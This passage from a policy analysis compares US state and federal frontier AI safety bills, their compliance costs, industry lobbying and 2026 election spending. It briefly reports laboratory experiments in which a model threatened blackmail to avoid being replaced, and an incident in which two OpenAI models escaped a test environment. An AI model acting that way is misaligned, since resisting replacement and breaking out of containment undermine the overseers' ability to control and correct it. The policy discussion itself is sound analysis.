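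| Who can change which companies are covered | The attorney general | The legislature, with advice from a state department |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to a state office |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Certain employees only |

The draft would have required a company with $200 million in revenue that trained a frontier model to write a full safety plan. The final law imposes lighter duties on such a company, such as publishing the model's release date, intended uses and supported languages.

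The narrower definition of an incident may matter more for safety than the lower fines. The theft of a frontier model's weights now counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model, the developer would not have to report the theft on that ground until someone was hurt, even though the state could use an earlier warning. A theft report costs a company very little to write, but it may embarrass the company or reveal weaknesses in its security.

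Few of these changes saved the largest developers much money. Dropping the audits might save them between $0.4 million and $15 million a year, by the rough budget given earlier. The higher revenue threshold did not help companies already far above it. Even the old maximum fine of $10 million equals only about 80 minutes of Anthropic's revenue in late 2026. The amendments did more to spare smaller companies, keep information confidential and make the law's requirements more predictable.

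Anthropic supported the bill and was the only frontier developer on the committee's lists of supporters and opponents. Anthropic wrote that the bill would formalize what it and other leading companies already did, and praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also argued that without a law, companies might cut back their safety work and disclosures to keep up with rivals. Labor unions, the University of California and many AI safety groups also supported the bill.

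The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed it unless Wiener made further changes. In a joint letter, these three associations called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations before any penalty. They considered the 15-day deadline for incident reports too rigid because a company might not know all the facts by then. They thought quarterly summaries of internal risks were unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal them. Some of these objections concern real costs, but the passages that the committee reprinted include no estimates of them.

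The associations also revived Newsom's argument against SB 1047. They wrote that SB 53 should focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, and quoted the working group's warning against thresholds based on company size. They had a point, because SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations that Newsom had criticized, adds a revenue threshold that the working group had advised against, and still doesn't distinguish between risky and harmless uses of a model.

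Newsom signed SB 53 even though it also regulates by size, so his objection to that approach in SB 1047 cannot have been decisive on its own. SB 53 requires a state department to give yearly advice on updating the definitions, which may have partly answered his objection, but only the legislature can act on that advice. The larger differences between the bills are that SB 53 has no release ban, much less legal risk and no new regulatory board, and that it grew out of a report Newsom had commissioned.

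### New York's rewrite of the RAISE Act

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York Assembly, sponsored the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. The bill was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53 in its most important respect, a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Its maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, or 10 and 30 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run. SB 1047 would have set the same maximums for the cheapest model it covered.

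Opponents attacked the bill's legality as well as its cost. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published in September, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) argued that the proposals in California and New York risked violating the US Constitution. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. Courts can strike down a state law that burdens commerce between states too heavily, and they thought the costs outside the two states would far outweigh the benefits inside them. On this view, a strict law might fail in court even if a governor was willing to accept the political damage of signing it.

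Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after winning the agreement to change it. The amended text differs from the one the legislature had passed in several ways:

- **The release ban is gone.**
- **The maximum fines are 90 percent lower.**
- **The amended act has no independent audits or whistleblower protection.** Both appeared in early versions of the bill. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) blames industry influence for the loss of the audits, but accounts differ on whether they were still in the text that the legislature passed.
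- **A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services administers the law.** It can write detailed rules.
- **The definition of catastrophic risk is broader in some respects.** It now includes a model that evades human control, and the casualty threshold is 50 people instead of 100. Gluck notes that the definition also lost language that would have counted a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

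Most of these changes made the act cheaper or less risky for developers. But cost is a poor explanation for dropping whistleblower protection, which is one of the cheapest duties. The power to write rules could raise costs later, and Ball, the critic of SB 1047, had warned about this kind of official discretion. Hochul seems to have cared more about making New York's law resemble California's than about minimizing developers' costs.

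The compromise didn't satisfy every critic. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, listed the signed act among the ten worst kinds of state AI policy, but opposition mattered less once the governor had accepted the bill.

It is unclear whether the strict version helped its supporters. If Hochul would have vetoed it, they needed to compromise, and starting with a demanding text gave them something to trade. They ended with a shorter deadline for incident reports than California's SB 53, higher fines for repeat violations and an office that can write rules. These gains are modest, but they suggest that a bill too strict to become law intact can still produce a somewhat stronger law than one that starts out weak.

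### How Illinois kept its audit

The Illinois bill passed the state House unanimously with the yearly audit in it. Only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

The technology associations NetChoice, the Computer and Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress opposed the audit requirement, arguing that it was premature because there were no certified auditors, established methods or agreed safety standards. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that a TechNet representative told legislators that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations". After the governor signed the bill, the newspaper column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) also argued that the law demands an audit by a profession that does not exist.

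The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights considers this objection weak. The audits don't start until 2028, which gives auditors time to develop their methods, and the requirement may encourage people to enter the profession. The auditor's job is also fairly modest, since it covers only compliance.

But the delay and modest scope can't explain why the audit survived in Illinois and not in California. The SB 53 draft would have postponed its audits even longer, until 2030, and those audits would also have checked only compliance, but California's legislators still dropped them. Something else must have changed between September 2025 and May 2026.

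One change was that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, whereas OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. In April 2026, OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer told an Illinois Senate committee that the company still preferred federal rules, but that Illinois, California and New York could together create a "de facto national direction of travel". OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Illinois legislators estimated that the three states have about 20 percent of the US population but 40 percent of its AI market, so a company could hardly avoid their rules by leaving one state.

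The earlier laws had also made the Illinois bill cheaper for developers to comply with, because the audit was the main new duty it added. An audit is a small expense for companies that earn billions and had already hired outside experts to test their models.

There was also new evidence that the risks were real. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the House, cited Mythos, along with an AI-assisted attack on a water utility and what he called the first mass shooting inspired by AI. Such cases make it easier to ask legislators to vote for an outside check.

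A vague framework makes the audit easy to pass, which gave the developers another reason to accept it. The NYU center points to phrases such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which no auditor could meaningfully check. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, acknowledged that a company could pass its audit and still release something risky. He called the law a huge step forward and wants the next step to be audits of the risks themselves. Those audits would be more useful and more expensive, and a bill requiring them might not have won the support of OpenAI and Anthropic.

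### Which explanations fit the record?

The explanation that cheaper bills pass fits events in California well, provided that cost includes legal risk. The same governor rejected Wiener's more expensive bill and signed his cheaper one. The explanation also fits the rewriting of the RAISE Act. It fits the Illinois law less well, because that law costs more to comply with than SB 53 and passed with almost no votes against it. The extra cost was probably small once the other two laws existed, but this defense changes the argument from strict bills failing to bills failing when they add a large new burden all at once. A state can avoid that by adding one duty at a time.

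Some people say that the later bills passed because they had a narrower scope. Fewer harms counted as catastrophic, and cloud companies no longer had duties. These changes removed some opponents, but the largest developers, which had fought hardest against SB 1047, remained covered. SB 53 is also broader than SB 1047 in one respect. Suppose that a company with $20 million in revenue trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $60 million. SB 1047 would not have covered the model, because the training cost less than $100 million, but under SB 53 the company has the lighter set of duties.

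The working group probably made it easier for Newsom to change his mind. He could present SB 53 as the product of his own experts, one of whom had opposed the earlier bill, rather than as a concession to Wiener. The group's specific recommendations seem to have mattered less than the fact that it had advised him, since the final law left out the independent checks it had favored and used a revenue threshold it had cautioned against. Hochul and Pritzker had not commissioned the group, but they benefited indirectly by signing laws that copied California's text.

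Newer evidence of risk can explain the outcome in Illinois better than the one in California. When California's SB 53 passed, the Assembly committee described the most serious risks as relatively speculative. It relied largely on laboratory experiments, such as one in which a model threatened blackmail to avoid being replaced. Ziosi observes that models did not find and exploit unknown software vulnerabilities or gain unauthorized access to outside databases until the following year.

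Uncertainty about the risks may have favored disclosure laws. In *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026), which compares the three enacted laws, John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Legislators who don't know which precautions work can still require companies to disclose what they are doing. If so, SB 53 would have been more attractive than SB 1047 even if complying with each had cost the same. This explanation is also consistent with Newsom's third objection, that California lacked the evidence to write stricter rules.

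Company support matches the outcomes most closely. Most large developers opposed SB 1047, Anthropic backed SB 53, and both Anthropic and OpenAI backed SB 315. This doesn't show that their support caused the bills to pass, because companies tend to endorse bills that cost them little or are likely to pass anyway. The Illinois audit requirement is better evidence of their influence, because Anthropic and OpenAI accepted it, most of the industry's associations opposed it, and the legislature sided with the two companies. Even so, nobody can tell whether the requirement would have survived if they had stayed neutral.

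Attempts in Congress and the White House to override state AI laws could have led states to weaken their bills to avoid becoming targets. Hochul signed the RAISE Act in the same month that President Trump ordered challenges to state AI laws. Federal pressure could also have led several states to adopt nearly identical laws, so that opponents could no longer complain of a confusing patchwork. Dunne (2026) thinks the three laws look deliberately coordinated. Pritzker cited federal inaction as a reason to sign and accused many politicians in Washington of being captive to the industry. SB 53 lets a state office accept compliance with a federal rule that is at least as strict, which reduces the risk of duplicate work.

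With only four bills, comparing individual provisions is more informative than counting laws. Safety frameworks appeared in all four bills and became law in three. Independent audits also appeared in some version of all four, but became law only in Illinois. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act both banned the release of unreasonably risky models, and neither ban became law. Duties tended to fail more often when they took more control away from the company and when their cost was harder to predict. A developer can budget for a report and get a quote for an audit, but it cannot know whether a court will find its next model unreasonably risky. The governors may therefore have been responding more to uncertainty about cost than to the expected cost.

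H.B. 4668, a bill pending in Michigan, could help distinguish between these explanations. It requires independent audits, as the Illinois law does, but it would cover developers that spent over $5 million on computing for a model and at least $100 million on all their models in a year, whatever their revenue. CSIS expects that Michigan's legislators might remove the audits or the coverage of cheaper models, as legislators in other states did. If the bill keeps both and passes without the support of the large developers, that would greatly weaken the argument that a costly bill needs the industry's consent.

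## Why has Congress not passed a frontier AI law?

As of December 2026, Congress had passed no law that puts safety duties on frontier developers. The many proposals ranged from requiring federal permits for the most powerful models to banning state AI rules while requiring nothing of companies. High costs probably kept the strictest proposals from passing. But the most promising attempt, a bipartisan House bill with audits and emergency powers, has met more resistance over its override of state laws than over its cost.

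| Proposal | Sponsors | Main duties | Largest likely costs | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit bill (2024) | Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group | Federal permit to train or release the most powerful models | Waiting for permits | No member of Congress introduced it |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Senators Hawley (R) and Blumenthal (D) | Federal testing program, with no deployment by companies that refuse to take part | Delay, exposure of secrets | Not passed |
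| AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | Representatives Lieu (D) and Moran (R) | Ability to shut models down, obedience to emergency orders | Suspended models | Not passed |
| FRONTIER Act (2026) | Representatives Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) and four others | Reports, audits, obedience to emergency orders | Suspended models, audits | Not passed |
| Great American AI Act draft (2026) | The same six | Reports, audits, whistleblower protection | Audits | Never introduced as a whole |
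| Ten-year moratorium on state AI laws (2025) | Republican leaders | None | None | Removed by the Senate in July 2025 |

Unfinished bills expire when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors will then have to introduce them again.

### The strictest proposals

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy published a model bill that would have created a federal agency to license the most powerful AI systems. By the earlier estimates, waiting for permission to release models could cost a developer of Anthropic's size billions of dollars a year, and a permit for training would add to that. No member of Congress sponsored the bill. This is only weak evidence that costly bills fail, because Congress ignores most model bills from small advocacy groups, including those with low compliance costs.

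Josh Hawley of Missouri and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut introduced their bill in September 2025. The Department of Energy would test models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and developers would have to hand over material such as code and model weights on request. A company that did not comply could not deploy its model and would owe at least $1 million for each day of violation. This is milder than a license because a company that complied could deploy its model even if the model did badly on the tests.

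The bill's minimum fine of $1 million a day is about half a percent of Anthropic's daily revenue, but the bill sets no maximum. The larger burdens would be any wait for the department's tests and the risk that someone steals the weights from the government.

The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to act against a system that might cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Building a shutdown system is probably cheap for a company that runs its models on its own computers, but an order to use it could be very expensive.

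### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft, a text that sponsors circulate for comment before they introduce a bill. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office shows that the draft covered much besides frontier models, including AI scholarships, notices to workers who lose their jobs because of AI, grants for the maintainers of open-source software, and a review of liquid cooling in data centers.

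Seven weeks later, the sponsors introduced only the frontier AI part, as H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. The table compares the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) with the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Model and incident reports | Developers above 10^26 operations and $50 million in yearly revenue | All developers above 10^26 operations |
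| Safety framework | Developers above $500 million in yearly revenue | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Audits | Every six months, of both compliance and the adequacy of precautions | Every year, of compliance with the framework |
| Extra duties for the very largest | None | Licensed assessments of adequacy, with reports at least every six months |
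| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No |
| Emergency orders | No | Yes |
| Money for the regulator | $100 million a year authorized for three years, plus fees | Registration fees |
| State laws it overrides | Laws specifically regulating model development | Laws on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting |
| End date | Three years for reports, audits and preemption | None |

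The new thresholds cover companies that spend heavily on AI but have little revenue. Suppose a startup has spent $3 billion on AI over three years and earned about $33 million a year. It would have no obligations under the draft, because its yearly revenue is below $50 million, but the bill requires it to have a safety framework and a yearly audit. The change also exempts some companies from audits. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue but only $800 million in AI spending over three years would have faced audits under the draft but does not under the bill.

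The heaviest duties apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. That is roughly five companies, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute. Each would pay for a compliance audit and at least two assessment reports a year. If each of the three cost as much as an audit in the budget given earlier, the total would be $1.1 million to $45 million. Even the high end is less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue.

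Two other changes could matter more than the number of audits. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days. The state laws leave those requirements largely to the companies. The Under Secretary could also raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them, even if more efficient training made smaller models dangerous.

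The emergency powers are the largest addition. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90 days, and the secretary could renew a final order only on a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

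By the earlier estimates, a 45-day delay to a new model would cost a developer of Anthropic's size between $90 million and $1.8 billion. If such a developer expected one order in a hundred years, the average yearly cost would be $0.9 million to $18 million, comparable to the cost of its audits. A developer that expected an order every few years would have much more reason to oppose the bill.

Recent events help explain why the sponsors made the bill stricter in this respect. They introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment. Lieu and Moran introduced their kill switch bill on the same day. Under the FRONTIER Act, loss of control of a model is reportable even if it harms nobody. The Canary Institute takes this to cover any model that breaks out of its test environment, though the bill does not define "loss of control".

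As in New York, cost is unlikely to be why whistleblower protection was dropped from the bill. The draft would have given workers who suffered retaliation their jobs back and twice their lost pay. The bill lets any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but an employee who did so would have no new protection against being fired. State whistleblower rules would probably survive, since whistleblower protection is not one of the three subjects on which the bill overrides state law.

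### The dispute over audits

Industry groups objected to the draft's audits mainly because they worried that audits would expose confidential information and be impractical. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice warned that the audits and data sharing "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In July, the technology associations CCIA and SIIA (2026) opposed a Massachusetts bill that would require a yearly audit, citing "significant practical and implementation concerns".

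Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, supported the federal audits and argued that going without them would be riskier. Other critics doubted that private auditors were enough. J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told the Examiner that without federal staff to enforce them, the requirements were "just words on paper". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should do the checking at first, because no independent market for it exists yet, and gradually hand the work to approved private firms.

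The sponsors partly answered the objection that there are no qualified auditors. The draft would have required audits to start within a year of enactment. Under the bill, the licensed assessments would start a year after the government first licenses an organization that can take on a client. Companies would not have to hire auditors who don't exist, but the assessments would never begin if the government never licensed such an organization. The simpler compliance audits would start after a year regardless of licensing.

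The objection that the assessments would be subjective is harder to answer. An assessor would have to judge whether, given the developer's precautions, a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits and might cause a disaster costing $10 trillion. If the assessor puts the probability of disaster at 0.1 percent, the expected harm is $10 billion and the model passes, but at 1 percent the harm is $100 billion and it fails. Nobody can reliably tell these two probabilities apart for a new kind of accident.

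Both texts would protect licensed auditors from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. This could keep their fees down, since auditors in the Sarbanes-Oxley era did so much extra work partly because they feared blame. Auditors would still have a reason to be thorough, because they could lose their license if a model they had verified proved too dangerous. The bill adds an exception for auditors that identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer did not carry out.

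### Preemption as a bargain

Developers may accept federal duties in return for relief from state ones. Suppose a federal law would cost a company $30 million a year, existing state laws cost it $10 million, and it expects future state laws to cost another $40 million. Replacing all the state laws with the federal one would save the company $20 million a year. If it expected future state laws to cost only $10 million, the replacement would instead cost it an extra $10 million a year. Strict state bills can therefore make a federal law more attractive to companies, even if most of the bills fail. The Massachusetts bill, for example, would require audits from January 2027, a year earlier than Illinois.

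TechNet's behavior fits this account. Its representative in Illinois attacked the state's audit as subjective. TechNet later called the Great American AI Act draft "a constructive starting point", although its audits were more frequent and more demanding. In saying this, TechNet did not endorse the audits, and trade groups are often polite to sponsors they hope to influence.

Congress first considered preempting state AI laws without imposing safety duties in exchange. In 2025 Republican leaders put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. The Future of Privacy Forum recounts that they shortened it to five years in search of a compromise, and that in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The margin overstates the opposition, because even Senator Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading advocate in the Senate, voted to remove it after the compromise collapsed. Still,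 the moratorium failed even though it would have imposed no compliance costs on developers, so low compliance costs are not enough to pass a bill.

President Trump pursued part of the same goal with his December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, but the order could not cancel those laws. Companies that want certainty therefore still need Congress to act, which gives supporters of safety duties bargaining power.

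The Great American AI Act draft offered such a trade and drew a hostile response. A document from Trahan's office described the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft did not distinguish this from preemption. The draft would also have overridden a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

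Supporters of both parties opposed the draft. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", and the presidents of the teachers' and flight attendants' unions gave it a "hard no". Steinhauser liked the audits but wanted the states to keep leading. The House Democrats' commission on AI found the draft inadequate for the scale of the problem, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026).

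LawAI, a legal research institute, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but thought Congress should not pass it as written. It recommended narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers, and the FRONTIER Act has both. States could still make rules about the use of AI, the protection of children and their own purchases of AI. California's law on training data would probably survive too, because it isn't about catastrophic risk. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the three states' frontier AI laws as the bill's targets.

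The bill's preemption covers fewer subjects than the draft's but lasts longer. Under the draft, states would have regained their powers after three years unless Congress renewed the law, which would have given companies a reason to negotiate again. The bill makes both the federal duties and the preemption permanent, so a future Congress that wanted to strengthen the duties would have nothing comparable to offer companies in return.

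The Canary Institute found another weakness in the bill: the preemption of state laws doesn't depend on the duties the bill imposes on companies. If a court struck down the disclosure requirements, perhaps after a challenge from an industry group, the ban on state disclosure laws could remain. Companies would then be free of state disclosure laws without having to meet the federal requirements. The institute thinks one added sentence would fix this.

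### The withdrawal of two models without a new law

In early June 2026, the executive branch took a stricter step than Congress had been able to agree on. President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework for developers to share certain models with the government before release, so that officials could assess risks to national security and cybersecurity. The government gets access up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), and the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

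Less than two weeks later, the Commerce Department issued the export control directive that led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls let the government restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, even inside the United States. Congress had passed the underlying law years earlier, so the department did not need a new vote from Congress. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's article describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

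Anthropic does not appear to have disclosed how much the withdrawal cost it. Its revenue still grew by almost half from the second quarter to the third, though it might have grown faster without the interruption.

The episode shows a limit of the argument that strict rules are too costly to adopt. Opponents have several chances to block a new law, but an agency that already has the legal power can impose a heavy burden on its own. A developer that helps defeat a licensing bill may therefore face less predictable agency action instead. LawAI argued that the Fable incident showed the need for a framework that is transparent, legally sound and democratically legitimate.

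The FRONTIER Act would replace such improvised action in some cases. Its emergency orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The secretary would have to state the grounds for an order and the conditions for lifting it, and justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one. But an administration could still use export controls if it gave a different reason, such as keeping a model from foreign governments.

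The new procedure would not necessarily be less burdensome for the company either. The June controls lasted 19 days, while a provisional order could last 45. The developer could ask the secretary to lift the order and would get an answer within 14 days. Until the secretary made the order final, courts could hear only constitutional claims against it.

### Amodei's five principles

The most demanding recent outline for federal legislation comes from the head of a company that it would regulate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five principles:

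1. **Risk assessments:** developers must assess the risks of the models they release commercially.
2. **Testing and auditing:** outsiders check the models and the companies.
3. **Embedded evaluators:** independent experts work inside each company with access like an employee's.
4. **Speed limits:** the law prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors.
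5. **Pacing the frontier:** the law also governs how fast the most advanced models improve.

The outline would let the government block risky training and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. By the earlier estimates, this wait could delay a company's research by several weeks and cost far more than audits. Amodei rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

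David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that an industry shapes regulation to its own benefit, as Stigler thought industries usually do. The charge has some merit, because Anthropic already works with embedded evaluators and has taken other voluntary steps toward the framework. A law would therefore add less to its costs than to those of a competitor that has done neither. A leading company might also welcome a rule that slowed its competitors.

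But a wait before internal use is an odd choice for a company that only wants to protect its lead, because it would do the most harm to the developer whose new model speeds up research the most. That developer may well be Anthropic. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, although some of them would presumably lose from rules written to favor Anthropic. They could instead have a shared interest in keeping out newcomers. The outline alone isn't enough to tell, because the answer depends on which companies a bill covers and whether it raises costs for the leaders too.

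Amodei argues that when one company adopts a safety practice, competitors copy it to attract staff and customers. If he is right, Anthropic's voluntary steps could make a later law cheaper for the whole industry to comply with. Competitors are less likely to copy a wait of 60 to 90 days, because a company that waits alone falls behind.

### How far does cost explain the deadlock?

Only a few percent of the bills introduced in a typical Congress become law, so the failure of any one bill is weak evidence about its cost. The FRONTIER Act has also had little time to advance. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees on July 23 and had taken no further action as of September. The summer recess and an election campaign followed the referral, and Trahan proposed a revised version in November.

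Committees are another obstacle. Energy and Commerce shares the bill with Science, Space, and Technology, and either could hold it up. The draft also covered criminal fraud, employment and education, so it would probably have needed approval from more committees. Removing those parts made the bill easier to handle, but also removed benefits that might have won over members with little interest in frontier AI.

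Members also disagree about who should regulate. Hawley and Blumenthal chose the Department of Energy, Lieu and Moran chose Homeland Security, and Obernolte and Trahan chose Commerce. CSIS notes that disputes over definitions and scope, which may seem small, have often been serious obstacles to legislation. Such disputes can have little to do with companies' costs. For example, a developer would spend about the same on a safety report whichever department received it.

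Industry opposition is probably part of the reason. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers thought the draft was unlikely to get out of committee or pass the House because some companies and members of Congress opposed it. But the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* attributes the heavy criticism of the draft to preemption. Lowering the cost of audits would not have won over Roy or the unions.

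A presidential veto is another possible obstacle. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as skeptical of strict requirements on companies. But the administration imposed a very strict requirement that same month, and Amodei notes that a later White House accord advocated embedded evaluators or similar steps across the industry. The administration may object less to burdening developers than to losing its own freedom of action. If so, it has a reason to oppose the FRONTIER Act's limits on presidential power even if the bill costs companies little.

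Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will choose the committee chairs from January. This could help a strict bill get a hearing, but it could also make a deal on preemption harder to reach. Many Democrats want stronger duties and fewer limits on the states, while the administration has sought a light federal law that overrides state laws.

In that bargain, cutting compliance costs can make a bill less likely to pass. If sponsors removed the audits and emergency powers from the FRONTIER Act but kept the preemption, developers would like it better, and the White House might too. But members who had accepted the loss of state laws in return for those protections would no longer have a reason to vote for it, and without them the bill would probably fall short of 60 votes in the Senate.

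## How much do industry money and public opinion change what can pass?

A bill's chance of passing can change a great deal while its text and cost stay the same. The morning after the November 2026 midterms, Hashim (2026) estimated in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats. They would then need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, down from 13. Companies, campaigners and voters all try to change a bill's chances in this way, and AI companies spent record sums trying to do so in 2025 and 2026.

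### Lobbying

Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* lists the companies' disclosed spending on federal lobbying on all subjects in 2025, including $26.29 million for Meta and $2.99 million for OpenAI. Anthropic spent $3.1 million that year and more than that in the first half of 2026. Quartz (2026) gives second-quarter totals of $1.97 million for Anthropic and $1.2 million for OpenAI. In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 percent more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

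These totals do not show how much money opposed safety laws, because companies disclose which subjects they lobbied on but not how much they spent on each. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards among Anthropic's subjects in the second quarter. Steinhauser, the safety campaigner who backed federal audits, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", but that leaves out Anthropic, which has supported several safety bills and now outspends OpenAI on lobbying.

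Lobbying is cheap compared with what the strictest rules might cost. Suppose a developer spends $10 million fighting a bill. If the bill would cost it $50 million a year (the high estimate given earlier for reporting and audits), the campaign must lower the bill's chance of passing by 20 percentage points to pay for itself within a year. If the bill would cost it $3.6 billion a year (the high estimate for permission before release), lowering the chance by 0.3 points is enough. A company that cares only about profit should therefore spend far more to fight a bill that requires permission before release than one that requires reporting.

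### Two rival campaign networks

AI companies and investors also paid for election advertising through super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to figures from the tracker Tech Influence Watch cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

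Most of the attention went to two networks with opposite aims. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (Earle, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to its affiliate, Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money for elections. This condition has a limited effect because it can free other donors' money for campaigns.

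This split weakens the advantage that a small, well-organized industry usually has over a large, scattered public, because that advantage depends on the companies wanting the same thing. Here, one developer helped fund the campaign for rules that another developer's president was paying to prevent.

### The Bores race

The networks' most expensive race was Alex Bores's run for Congress in a Manhattan district. Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, came second in the Democratic primary in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Outside spending from all groups passed $40 million, making this the most expensive House primary of the year.

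Leading the Future said it supported AI regulation but wanted Congress to take the lead. Before the vote, Bores warned that the attacks would deter other legislators from regulating AI (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). A super PAC can have this effect without winning many races, because a legislator who fears an $8 million campaign may never introduce a bill, though nobody can count the bills dropped for this reason.

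The result is poor evidence that voters reject AI safety laws. Leading the Future punished the sponsor of a law it disliked, but the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The threat of retaliation also didn't stop the Illinois legislature, which passed its audit bill by a wide margin less than four weeks before the primary. However, OpenAI supported that bill, so Illinois legislators had less reason to fear it.

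### The November results

The networks became cautious after the primaries. Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the super PACs had realized how unpopular AI had become.

In November, the industry's candidate lost the competitive race where it spent the most. Leading the Future's Republican arm and a group that favors data centers spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1 to 46.7 percent. In Montana, Leading the Future spent $590,428 on Aaron Flint, a Republican who conceded.

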